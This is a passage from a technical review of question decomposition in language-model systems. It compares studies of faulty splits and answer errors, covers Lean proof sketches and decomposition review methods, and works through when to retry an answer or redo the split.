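When each model was measured on each game separately, errors in breaking down the problem ranged from 3.4 to 14.0 percent and solving errors from 79 to 95 percent. Arithmetic errors alone made up about half of all failures, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether they count as solving errors.

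Two of the published examples suggest that many do not. Both concern a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts exactly two squares vertically. In one, the model generates subquestions about whether row and column numbers add up to a prime, and concludes that the piece can move only to squares where they do. The annotators called this a breakdown error because the subquestions were irrelevant. In the other, which they called a solving error, the model calculates the straight-line distance from b1 to i3 as about 7.28 squares and concludes that the piece can move to any square within a distance of about 8.

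The distance of 7.28 is correct, so a perfect answerer would return the same figure. But nobody could tell from a list of distances that the piece moves in two stages. By the perfect-answers test, the distance question is therefore a faulty split, just like the question about primes.

If every arithmetic error were counted as a faulty split, faulty splits would account for 49 to 68 percent of failures, depending on the model and the game. Those figures are probably too high, because some of these traces may contain a sensible subquestion that the model answered with the wrong kind of calculation. There are too few published examples to show how many do, so the share of faulty splits could plausibly lie anywhere between the original figures and these.

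One can defend the original label by taking the subquestion to be "What rule fits these moves?", which makes the distance rule a wrong answer to a good question. But a model reasoning in one continuous context doesn't mark where a subquestion begins, so the label depends on how finely the annotator divides the reasoning. In a system with separate answerers, the annotator doesn't have to make this choice, because the trace records exactly what each answerer was asked. An answerer asked for the distance from b1 to i3 would have no error of its own to correct.

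Arithmetic is sometimes relevant in these games. In the dice game, one special rule makes a roll win if its total is prime, so the model is right to ask about primes there, although the same question is a mistake for the chess piece. The model has to work out when to ask it without knowing the rule. Choosing what to ask is most of the problem here, much as sceptics of factored cognition expect it to be in hard tasks.

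The researchers also tried a separate remedy for each kind of error. For breakdown errors, they gave the models a three-stage template for listing the game's elements, proposing rules and checking them. For solving errors, they supplied a worked example that avoided arithmetic. For summary errors, they set a limit of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The template was among the most useful remedies in chess, where breakdown errors were rarest, and in blackjack. The worked example helped more than the template in Texas Hold'em, where breakdown errors were most common, and in dice. If the labels had identified the causes correctly, the template should have helped most in Texas Hold'em and least in chess.

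The remedies overlap, so this isn't a clean test. The template includes an instruction for the model to check its rule, which could prevent a solving error, and the worked example includes a statement that no mathematics is needed, which changes the questions the model generates. Using all three remedies together usually worked best. But the mismatch is another reason not to choose a repair from these counts alone.

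### Models that fail with a correct split

Supplying the split shows more directly that answers can fail on their own. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge.

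All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of the runs entirely right. If the chance of an error had been constant, accuracy would have been about 95.5 percent per turn, but the chance rose as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the model did at turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too.

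Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced it in models that answered directly. So a decomposition system that gives each leaf a fresh context should suffer less from self-conditioning than this experiment suggests. MAKER is an extreme example of such a system, with a separate call for every move.

In another test, written reasoning let models add many more numbers in one turn while being right at least 80 percent of the time. Without it, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are 2025 models, and Sinha and colleagues warn that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

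The experiment's headline figures include both leaf errors, in the sense used here, and combining errors. Looking up a number is a leaf, while adding it to the total is a combining step. When the researchers tested the two operations separately, the models were much more accurate on each than on the full task.

Sinha and colleagues also used the result to dispute a claim by Shojaee and colleagues that models which fail on longer puzzles lack a real ability to reason. They argue that the models followed the right plan for many steps before failing, so the models must have known the plan and failed to carry it out. Their experiment shows that execution errors can produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that such errors caused the failures in those puzzles, where a model could also lose track of the plan halfway.

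Errors on real questions can also come from missing facts. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, prepared gold splits for 1,433 questions from six question sets and checked every split by hand. Nine models answered from memory, without search. They answered the question directly, received the whole split and answered all its subquestions in one call, or answered one subquestion at a time without seeing the root question. The last method resembles *Decomposed Prompting* by Khot and colleagues (2023), which helped popularize splitting as a way to raise accuracy.

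The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the sets, Bamboogle (123 questions) and the harder MuSiQue.

| Model | Bamboogle: direct | Whole split | One at a time | MuSiQue: direct | Whole split | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 39.8 | 48.0 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 |
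| GPT-5.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

The split helped the Llama models a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had little room to improve on Bamboogle but plenty on MuSiQue, where seeing the whole split raised its score by only 0.4 points and answering one subquestion at a time lowered its score by 7.8 points. If the gold splits are sound, leaf or combining errors made nearly half of GPT-5.1's final answers on MuSiQue wrong even when it could see the whole split.

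Madhwal and colleagues attribute most of this to missing knowledge. When a frontier model's direct answer differed from its answer with the whole split, both were wrong 67 percent of the time. A split can show which fact a model needs but can't supply it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers never gave the models correct leaf answers to see how many failures would disappear.

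They suggest that the drop with separate subquestions comes from shortcuts. A model may connect the root question with its answer without knowing the facts in between, but a step-by-step procedure requires those facts. Another possibility is that some subquestions became ambiguous once the model could no longer see the root question. Hand-checking the split as a whole might not catch this ambiguity, which would be a fault in the split by the definitions used here.

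The large gains for the weaker models also call for some caution. The prompt with the whole split included worked examples, whereas the direct prompt had only instructions, so part of the gain may come from the examples. Direct answering also isn't the same as using the model's own split, so the experiment can't show how often these models would have split the questions badly. In a small extra check, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote usable splits in most of the cases the researchers inspected, which suggests questions of this kind are not especially hard to split.

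### When a sound split asks for facts that are not there

Missing knowledge can also make it harder to choose the subquestions. In *PRoH*, Zai, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions from a database of linked facts, where one link can join several things, such as a video game and the two companies that made it. They point out that a model that plans from general knowledge may write subquestions the database can't answer, so their decomposer first receives a sketch of the relevant part of the database. It then revises the later subquestions as answers come in.

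A subquestion that the database can't answer doesn't make a split faulty under the perfect-answers test, which assumes that every subquestion gets a correct answer. But the decomposer can fix the problem by choosing different subquestions that the database can answer, while a better answerer using the same database can't. An analyst who sees only that a subquestion got no answer would probably blame the answerer.

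To measure how much each feature contributed, the researchers removed the features one at a time and tested the system on 200 questions from each of three subjects. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

| Version | Agriculture | Computer science | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 58.49 | 59.47 | 69.39 |
| Decomposer gets no sketch of the database | 53.70 | 53.67 | 64.59 |
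| Answerer gets no source text | 53.55 | 54.75 | 63.76 |
| All five tested features removed | 51.93 | 51.96 | 55.84 |

Removing either the decomposer's sketch or the answerer's source text lowered scores by about five points, so neither role stands out as the bottleneck. But these losses can't simply be added together. In agriculture, the losses from removing each of five features separately add up to 25 points, while removing all five at once lowered the score by less than 7. Most of the features probably help with the same questions, so once one is gone, removing the others does little further harm.

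Zai and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On harder computer science questions, F1 rose from 67.12 with a 4-billion-parameter model to 75.97 with an 80-billion-parameter one. The same model did both the planning and the answering, so we can't tell from this gain which of the two had been limiting the system's performance.

### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in who chose the split, in what the answerer had to work with and in what the researchers measured.

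| Study | Who chose the split | What the answerer could use | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | A separate decomposer | Wikipedia search | Gain from a stronger model in each role |
| Jin and colleagues | The model that answered | A record of play | Labels on failed traces |
| Sinha and colleagues | The researchers | A list with every value | Accuracy over many steps |
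| Madhwal and colleagues | A model, with checks by hand | Its own memory | Accuracy with and without the split |
| Zai and colleagues | A model that saw part of the database | The database and its source text | Loss when a feature is missing |

The simplest explanation for part of the disagreement is that two of the groups ruled out faulty splits in advance. Sinha and colleagues supplied the steps, and Madhwal and colleagues supplied checked subquestions, so any errors had to come later. Their results show that good splits aren't enough, but they don't measure how often a system would make bad splits on its own.

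The amount of understanding a split requires also seems to matter. A decomposer has to read only one relation correctly to ask for a father's mother, but it needs some idea of what an unknown chess rule might be to ask useful questions about it. Comparing 2WikiMultihopQA with PopQA partly tests this explanation, because larger Qwen3 decomposers helped on 2WikiMultihopQA, where facts had to be linked, and made no difference on PopQA, where they didn't. For the games, the explanation is based on rereading the published examples, and nobody has relabelled the full set of traces with the perfect-answers test.

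Access to the necessary facts probably explains much of the difference between results with Wikipedia search and results from memory. Cai and colleagues and Madhwal and colleagues used questions from Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. With search, a small answerer did nearly as well as a much larger one, but without search, GPT-5.1 often failed even with a checked split. This explanation is an inference, because the models, the selection of questions and the prompts also differed. A direct test would compare the same answerer on the same gold splits with and without search.

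Differences in model strength are the explanation for the disagreement with the best experimental support. Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on the same questions and found that the benefit of a checked split almost disappeared for the strongest. Cai and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger answerer varied with the decomposer it was paired with. Neither experiment isolates strength completely, because models of different sizes also differ in training and knowledge. Even so, a finding that the decomposer or the answerer is the bottleneck may not hold when either model changes.

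Researchers studying the same system can reach opposite conclusions because they measure faults differently. Suppose a system fails on 100 questions, 20 because of faulty splits and 80 because of faulty answers to subquestions. A stronger decomposer would prevent 15 of the 20, but a stronger answerer would prevent only 10 of the 80, because most of the others concern facts missing from its sources. A researcher who labels the traces will report that faulty answers cause four fifths of the failures, while one who swaps in stronger models will report that the decomposer matters more. Both are right, but the system's owner couldn't learn from either result that the best repair might be to add better sources.

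No study has yet applied both methods to the same runs, so this last explanation is also an inference. Relabelling the arithmetic errors, by contrast, requires no new model or data, and it raises the share of faulty splits in the games from a small minority to as much as two thirds.

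## Checking a split before its subquestions are answered

Error analyses start from finished runs, in which the system has already answered every subquestion. The perfect-answers test can come earlier, because it assumes the answers are correct and so needs only placeholders.

### A check with placeholder answers

A reviewer, who can be a person or a model, can check a split in four steps:

1. Write a placeholder answer to each subquestion.
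2. Derive the parent's answer from the placeholders alone, one line at a time.
3. Look for a case in which every placeholder is right and the derived answer is wrong.
4. Read each subquestion without the parent question and see whether it has one clear meaning.

Suppose Priya uses a wheelchair and wants to know whether she can get from the street to seat B14, in the balcony of the Corn Hall theatre, without using stairs. The decomposer asks whether there is a step-free way from the street to the foyer and whether there is a lift to the balcony. The reviewer writes "yes" for both.

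In the derivation, the first placeholder takes Priya from the street to the foyer, and the second takes her from the foyer to the balcony. The next line should take her from the lift to seat B14, but no placeholder supports it. A reviewer who only asks whether the split looks sensible could easily miss this gap, since both subquestions are relevant. Writing out the derivation makes it harder to overlook.

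A single case then confirms the fault. In this case, the lift opens at the back of the balcony and row B is six steps further down, so Priya can't reach her seat even though both placeholder answers are right. The decomposer has to add a subquestion about the stretch from the lift to the seat.

Looking for such a case is worthwhile even when the derivation seems complete, because a line in it may contain an unnoticed assumption. To find one, the reviewer can suppose that Priya got stuck although every answer was right, and explain how. On a second pass, the reviewer might think of a lift that is out of order that evening. "Is there a lift?" would still get a correct yes, so the subquestion has to ask whether the lift will be working.

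On its own, the subquestion "Will the lift to the balcony be working?" doesn't specify the theatre or the date. A better version is "Will the public lift from the foyer to the balcony of the Corn Hall be working on the evening of 12 May?" Rewording can change what a subquestion covers, so the derivation has to be repeated with the final wording.

Placeholders should also include unwelcome answers, because the real answers aren't known yet. If there is no step-free way into the foyer, Priya might still get in through a side door next to the lift. The three subquestions therefore answer the original question if all the answers are yes, but a no to the first is not enough to answer it. The decomposer could ask about side doors now or wait until they matter, but either way the combining step must not treat that no as a final answer.

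Finding no such case is only weak evidence that a split is sound, because the reviewer may have missed one. For example, a reviewer who has never sat in a theatre balcony may not think of steps between the rows.

### Proof sketches with marked gaps

In formal mathematics, a program can check the derivation. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Lean temporarily accepts the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A proof sketch uses `sorry` for each unproved lemma, a smaller statement used to prove the theorem.

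The invented sketch below is for the theorem that n × (n + 1) is even for every natural number n.

```lean
theorem product_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have h1 : Even n → Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  have h2 : ¬ Even n → Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  by_cases h : Even n
  · exact h1 h
  · exact h2 h
```

The lines that begin with `have` state two lemmas, one for even n and one for odd n. The last three lines, the combining step, divide the problem into the two cases and use the matching lemma in each. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning about the gaps, which means the theorem follows if both lemmas hold. If the decomposer omits the odd case, Lean reports an unsolved goal for it, so no one has to think of the missing case.

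Several recent systems rely on this check. In *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), a model writes the sketch and Lean confirms that the assumed lemmas together imply the theorem. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) also copies each lemma out of the sketch as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that the separate statements still combine into a proof.

Copying a lemma can introduce an error, much as a subquestion can lose its meaning in a fresh context. Suppose a lemma says that n + 1 is even when n is odd, and the copy drops "when n is odd". The copy is false, but it implies the original lemma, so Lean still accepts the combined proof. The error shows only when someone tries to prove the copy. Varambally and colleagues list missing conditions among the common faults in their lemmas.

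After Lean accepts a sketch, it is still unknown whether each lemma is true and whether the prover (the answerer in these systems) can prove it. A bad sketch of the same theorem could use the single lemma that n + 1 is always even. Lean would accept this sketch because the product is even whenever n + 1 is, but the lemma is false for n = 2.

A false lemma makes the split faulty by the definitions used here. The lemma's subquestion is whether n + 1 is always even. The correct answer is no, and the theorem doesn't follow from that answer. Lean tested the split only with placeholders that assume every lemma is true. If a lemma is true but too hard for the prover, the split passes the test, although it may not be useful.

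### Lemmas that prove false or too hard

False lemmas are common on hard problems. In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a blueprint, which is a set of definitions and lemmas that lists what each lemma may rely on. A prover then worked on each lemma, given only that lemma and the items listed for it. If the prover found a counterexample, it could submit a proof that the lemma was false, and Lean would check that proof too.

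The researchers tested the system on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, with up to sixteen revisions of each blueprint. The prover disproved at least one lemma on 292 problems, or 43 percent, and no more than four on any one problem. These figures don't give the share of lemmas that were false, because they omit the total number of lemmas and any false lemmas that the prover failed to disprove.

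More often, the prover reached its text limit without proving or disproving the lemma. It then had to report whether the statement seemed wrong or the proof too hard, and suggest a repair. The first blueprints led to complete proofs of 200 problems, and revisions raised the total to 508. About three fifths of the solved problems needed at least one revision, though each revision also gave the prover another chance at the unproved lemmas.

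The table gives three of the repairs that Chung and colleagues describe.

| Problem | Trouble with the lemma | Change in the next blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 1971 A6 | It said that a non-decreasing function with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) must be a power of n, but the function that is always 0 is not | Added the condition f(1) = 1 |
| Putnam 1989 A6 | It said that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its binary digits, but Lean's library lists the digits in reverse | Moved the zero to the start and corrected the lemmas that relied on it |
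| Putnam 1985 B1 | It was true but too hard to prove in one go | Replaced it with a separate lemma for each case |

The lemma about binary digits is true in ordinary notation, where 5 is 101 and 10 is 1010. The decomposer got the mathematics right but the library's notation wrong. So the 292 problems include mistakes of strategy and also mistakes of translation, in which the exact meaning of the formal statement differs from the intended one.

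Other systems ask a model whether a lemma is true. Varambally and colleagues' system first makes four attempts at a proof, because attempts take little compute and a valid proof shows that the lemma is true. If all four fail, a general-purpose model judges whether the lemma is correct and provable. If not, the system sends the sketch back for revision with an explanation. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar judgement and deletes the unfinished subtree below a rejected lemma. A model can also judge lemmas that nobody can formally disprove, but it may be wrong, and a mistaken rejection discards a sound piece of the plan.

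A revision can keep parts of the original split. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that write proofs about whether computer tasks meet their deadlines. When the agent for one lemma fails, the main agent splits that lemma further and keeps the lemmas that already have proofs. Chung and colleagues' system does the same, although a change to an earlier lemma can reopen a later one that depends on it.

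The number of proved lemmas can overstate progress when later lemmas build on earlier ones. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, let the prover assume all the earlier lemmas in a sketch while it works on the next. This makes each step easier, but if an early lemma contradicts known facts, the prover can derive every later one from it, because anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem won't be wrongly accepted, since the false lemma never gets a proof, but the plan may have to be abandoned even with nine of its ten lemmas proved.

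### Sound sketches that make no progress

Lean accepts a sketch whose only lemma is the theorem itself, which is the formal version of repeating the root question as its own subquestion. In the system described in *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model therefore reviews every sketch after Lean accepts it. The model judges whether the lemmas are relevant, are easier than the goal and offer a plausible way to finish. The researchers warn that without this review, the system may keep expanding weak plans.

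A less obvious trick is to write several reasonable lemmas and then a final lemma that the others imply the theorem. The final lemma has a gap in place of its proof, so the sketch never shows how the pieces combine. The decomposer has in effect turned the combining step into another leaf, which may be the hardest one. The review instructions in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) call for rejecting such sketches, as well as lemmas that are false or simplify nothing.

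Another danger is a circular plan, in which two lemmas can each look easy because each assumes the other. The planning instructions in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) forbid a lemma from depending, even indirectly, on a statement it is meant to support. Kung and colleagues' system checks for such loops before it adds a split.

Some reviews take place before a sketch exists. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a model reads the plan, which is written in ordinary language, and judges each step separately. It has to rate a step's difficulty by how hard the step is to write in Lean, since a step that a mathematician would call obvious may need several more lemmas in Lean.

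Lean's acceptance of a plan means less for the blueprints of Chung and colleagues than for a sketch with a complete combining step, because the blueprints start with gaps in the proofs of both the main theorem and the lemmas. At that stage, Lean checks that the statements are well formed, and a further check rules out loops. Whether the lemmas imply the theorem becomes clear only when the prover attempts the theorem.

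Even with a complete formal check, a system still needs a model that can write good splits. Varambally and colleagues tested their system on PutnamBench with two general-purpose models writing the sketches, keeping the prover and Lean checks the same. The system solved 70.0 percent of the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.3 percent with gpt-oss-120b, which is about as many as the prover solved without splitting. The general-purpose model also judged lemmas and wrote short proofs, so the gap isn't due to the splits alone.

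### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Outside mathematics, a person or a model has to judge whether answers to the subquestions would support an answer to the original question. Ought's experiment with film reviews tested how well people make this judgment when each person sees only one step.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements, with at least four people rating every step they analysed. They accepted a root claim only if the combined rating for each step in its tree passed a threshold. For comparison, some judges saw a root claim with no evidence, and others saw it with quotations but no subclaims.

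| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Root claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each row after seeing the data. They wanted few false acceptances, which is why the judges rejected so many true claims. At the more ordinary threshold, which produced the nine false acceptances reported earlier, the judges also rejected 12 true claims, so they got 21 of the 49 trees wrong. The results don't establish whether adding subclaims helped.

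The judges caught some bad arguments. At least one step got a combined rating below 25 percent in nine trees with a false root claim and in one tree with a true root claim. But individual ratings of the same step varied widely, and the average rating was usually above 50 percent even for false claims. People seem to accept a step unless something on the page looks wrong, which would make a missing subclaim hard to notice.

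The judges could have avoided some of the mistakes with the information they had. For example, a judge of the claim about the film banned in China could have imagined a critic who was glad about the film's art rather than its politics. But the judges had to give a probability, not search for a counterexample. Explicitly asking them for a counterexample, as in the third step of the check for Priya's theatre visit, might help, though this experiment didn't test that.

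Other mistakes depended on facts elsewhere in the review. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats" to comment on their immaturity, though they were in their twenties. The review mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate, but a judge who saw only the short quotations could not have known that.

A reviewer who sees only a parent question and its subquestions is in a similar position. They can notice that no subquestion covers the stretch from the lift to the seat, but they can't tell whether it has steps. They don't need to know, as long as they can add a subquestion instead of having to pass or fail the split. Ought similarly suggested changing its own experiment to let experts write their rebuttals as claims as well as quotations.

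The 12 rejected true claims show why the check should not be too strict. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the rejections. In six, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous, as when a whole paragraph made it clear that the critic liked a film but no single sentence did. A strict reviewer would similarly reject some sound splits whose parts support the answer only when taken together.

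### Comparing several splits of one question

A system can also produce several splits and pick the best. In *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models*, Tarasov and Shridhar (2024) ran an early test of a way to rate them. They had GPT-3.5 write three splits for each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and then answer each set of subquestions. The same model also rated three times whether each subquestion was useful.

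The ratings only weakly predicted which splits would work. About 90 percent of the subquestions were rated useful all three times. Splits with no negative rating led to the right answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for splits with at least one. Using the average rating to pick out the failed split from a pair in which the other succeeded would work about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

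One reason may be that rating subquestions separately can't reveal a missing one. Both of the original subquestions about Priya's visit are useful, so that split would get a perfect score. The design also made the splits matter less, because the model could see the original problem while it answered, and in the example that Tarasov and Shridhar print, the last subquestion repeats the problem's question. Rating the whole set on whether it settles the parent question would be closer to what the perfect-answers test requires.

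Choosing among splits also works only if at least one of them is sound. The results from the three splits suggest that often none of them is sound when they all come from one model. The right-hand column below is calculated from the overall success rate of 68 percent.

| Splits that led to the right answer | Share of problems | Expected share if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 3% |
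| One | 11% | 21% |
| Two | 15% | 44% |
| All three | 54% | 31% |

All three splits failed together about six times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. One possible cause is that the splits shared omissions. Another is that some problems are harder than others. The same model also answered all the subquestions, so it may have made the same arithmetic mistake each time.

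Sampled splits are still likely to share omissions, because they all come from the same model given the same question and instructions. Random sampling changes the wording and order of the subquestions, but probably has less effect on what they cover. Suppose a decomposer omits a needed subquestion in 40 percent of its splits. If the omissions are independent, five splits will all omit it only about 1 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the decomposer always omits it on 30 percent of questions, and omits it one time in seven on the rest. The overall rate is still 40 percent, but now all five splits omit it about 30 percent of the time.

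Chung and colleagues found something similar with nine competition problems. They ran their system on each problem between 4 and 12 times without success. They then gave the decomposer an ordinary-language proof by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to guide the first blueprint, and changed no other settings. With a comparable number of runs, the system solved all nine, so for these problems a plan from another source helped far more than a few more samples from the same one. The new plan may have helped because it was better rather than merely different, and more runs without it might eventually have succeeded.

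In formal mathematics, the only drawback of pursuing several splits is the time it takes. Kung and colleagues' system stores alternative splits of the same goal and counts the goal as proved once all the lemmas in any one split have proofs. A split with a false lemma can't produce a false theorem. With ordinary questions, however, a faulty split can produce a confident wrong answer, so somebody has to decide which result to trust when the splits disagree.

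For that reason, the differences between splits are more informative than a vote. Suppose a second decomposer is instructed to organise its subquestions by obstacle. Its subquestions for Priya's visit are where there are steps between the street and seat B14, and whether each set has a ramp or lift beside it. The reviewer can then check these against the first split and find that its answers wouldn't settle them, because nothing in it covers the rows of the balcony. The comparison reveals the missing case even if neither the first decomposer nor the reviewer had thought of steps there.

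## Deciding whether to redo the split or the answers

No check catches every faulty split, so an operator will eventually get a wrong answer without knowing what caused it. The operator can have the answerer retry a leaf, which takes little effort but can't fix a faulty split. The operator can also ask the decomposer for a new split, which may fix the fault but usually discards the work below the old split.

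Reading the trace carefully would often show whether to redo the split or the answers, but it can take a person half an hour. A retry may take only seconds, and even a failed one gives some information about where the fault is.

### Learning from failed retries

In an invented example, a wrong answer comes from a faulty split with probability 0.4 and from a leaf error with probability 0.6. The operator knows which leaf to suspect. Answering that leaf again fixes a leaf error 70 percent of the time but never fixes a faulty split.

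If the retry fails, either the split is faulty (0.4) or there was a leaf error that survived (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). The probability of a faulty split is now 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.18), or about 0.69. After n failed retries, it is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3ⁿ)

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that redoing a faulty split corrects it half the time, since the decomposer may repeat its mistake. The column leaves out the chance that the new split also fixes a leaf error.

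| Failed retries | Probability of a faulty split | Chance that the next retry works | Chance that a new split works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

After one failed retry, a new split is more likely to work than another retry, but it also takes more work. The better next move is the one with the higher chance of success per step. In the earlier tree of 22 steps, redoing a leaf takes 4 steps, redoing a split on the second level takes 11, and redoing the top split takes all 22. The operator should therefore give up on the leaf after two failed retries if the suspect split is on the second level, and after three if it is at the top. When the new split can keep the old answers, as when the club treasurer only has to add a question about lunch, it may take no more work than a retry, and the operator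 should then redo the split after one failed retry.

All this assumes that somebody can tell the result is still wrong. Lean detects incomplete proofs, and the treasurer finds out when the bill arrives. But a person who asks for Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother usually doesn't know who she was, and getting a different answer the second time doesn't show which one is right. An unreliable check also makes a failed retry weaker evidence of a faulty split. If the check rejects a fifth of the right answers, one failed retry raises the probability of a faulty split to only 0.60. A check that accepts wrong answers is worse, because the operator stops looking for the error.

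The calculation also assumes that every retry has a fresh 70 percent chance of curing a leaf error. Suppose instead that 70 percent of leaf errors are random slips, which the first retry always cures, and the rest come from facts missing from the answerer's sources, which no retry can cure. The probability of a faulty split then rises to 0.69 after the first failure and stays there however many more retries fail. In a milder case, where a fifth of leaf errors are permanent and the first retry still cures 70 percent overall, the probability levels off at about 0.77.

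An operator who keeps retrying a leaf in the same way may become far too sure that the split is at fault. Voting on the leaf has the same weakness, since it amounts to many similar retries at once. Changing something each time, such as the model or the source it searches, is better because a failure then rules out more of the possible leaf errors.

### Repairing a procedure from its traces

Someone who uses the same kind of split for many questions can repair the procedure instead of a single run. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought did this for Elicit, its research assistant for scientific papers. A developer works through five steps:

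1. Write a simple split whose parts a language model can do.
2. Run it on questions with known answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Read the traces of the failures and find the component that went wrong.
5. Improve that component, for example by splitting it further, giving it more context or changing its prompt, then return to step 2.

Ought also built a tool that shows the inputs and outputs of each model call. Developers can use it to see whether the system found the wrong part of a paper or misread the right part.

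All three test tasks began with the same split. One model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question, and another wrote an answer from that paragraph. The table gives accuracy on questions not used during development.

| Task | Before | After | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% | New subquestions |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% | Better selection and answering within the same two-step split |
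| Answer questions about language-processing papers (the QASPER set) | 38% | 69% | The same repairs as for the second task |

On the placebo task, the original system wrongly concluded that 14 trials had no placebo. In all 14, the first step had missed the paragraph that most clearly mentioned the placebo. These were leaf errors by the definitions used here, because finding that paragraph would have been enough to get the right answer. But the developers fixed them by changing the split. The new version asked what each paragraph indicated about a placebo and combined the answers. It also listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any of them received a placebo.

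Accuracy at deciding whether there was a placebo rose from 71 to 98 percent on 48 trials. The traces showed that nearly all of this gain came from asking about each paragraph, not from the questions about groups. For the descriptions, the system also drew on several relevant paragraphs instead of one. The gain there, from 25 to 65 percent, is less certain because it was measured on only 20 trials.

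For the question about participants, four fifths of the original errors were false reports that the paper gave no information. All of these came from picking the wrong paragraph. Supplying the right paragraphs, in effect a substitution test, raised accuracy from 53 to 77 percent. The researchers therefore worked on the selection step first, and later found that the answering step needed work too.

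They tried several repairs on this task and two related ones: listing the experiments in a paper and listing the groups in each experiment.

| Version | Experiments | Groups | Keeping to the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection method | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection, plus a step that removes unneeded paragraphs | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection, plus a step that adds missing context to paragraphs | 65% | 75% | 54% |
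| New selection, plus worked examples for the answering step | 70% | 86% | 70% |

The two versions with an extra step changed the split. They helped with listing experiments but made the other two tasks worse. Worked examples changed only how the model answered, and they helped with all three tasks. They showed the model how much detail to give, such as actual figures instead of a remark that most participants kept to the treatment. The examples could also count as a clearer subquestion, since the original wording didn't ask for figures.

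The new selection method is also hard to classify. It recognised relevant paragraphs better, which improved the answers, but it could also pass on several paragraphs instead of one. This fixed a faulty split for papers that spread the information over several paragraphs, because the original step had asked for only one. The published gains combine the effects of both changes.

In the placebo task, a new split fixed what were mostly leaf errors, so the repair doesn't always have to match the fault. However, Reppert and colleagues always had the right answers to compare against, and a person diagnosed the failures. They hope models will eventually do this work, but these case studies don't test whether models can.

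### Crowd workers who split tasks for one another

Ought's developers were experts who saw many traces of the same task. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic*, had paid crowd workers do the splitting. In their system, Turkomatic, a requester posts a complex job, and workers can split it into smaller tasks for other workers. The requester can watch the plan develop, change tasks or solutions, and ask for new solutions.

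Workers who planned without supervision were only partly successful. When the requester stepped in, the work improved substantially. This supports the view that a good split takes some understanding of the whole job, which the requester has and a passing worker may not. But requesters could correct solutions as well as splits, so better splits may account for only part of the improvement.

### Splitting only when a direct attempt fails

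A system can also avoid some faulty splits by not splitting questions that the answerer can already handle. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a method for language models. The answerer first attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports a failure, a decomposer splits the task into steps, typically three to five, and the same procedure applies to each step. For example, if the model can't find a mug in an unfamiliar house, the decomposer may tell it to look on the countertop or, failing that, in the cabinet. The splitting stops at a fixed depth.

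The researchers tested the method with GPT-3.5 on a text game about household tasks (ALFWorld), an online shopping task (WebShop) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
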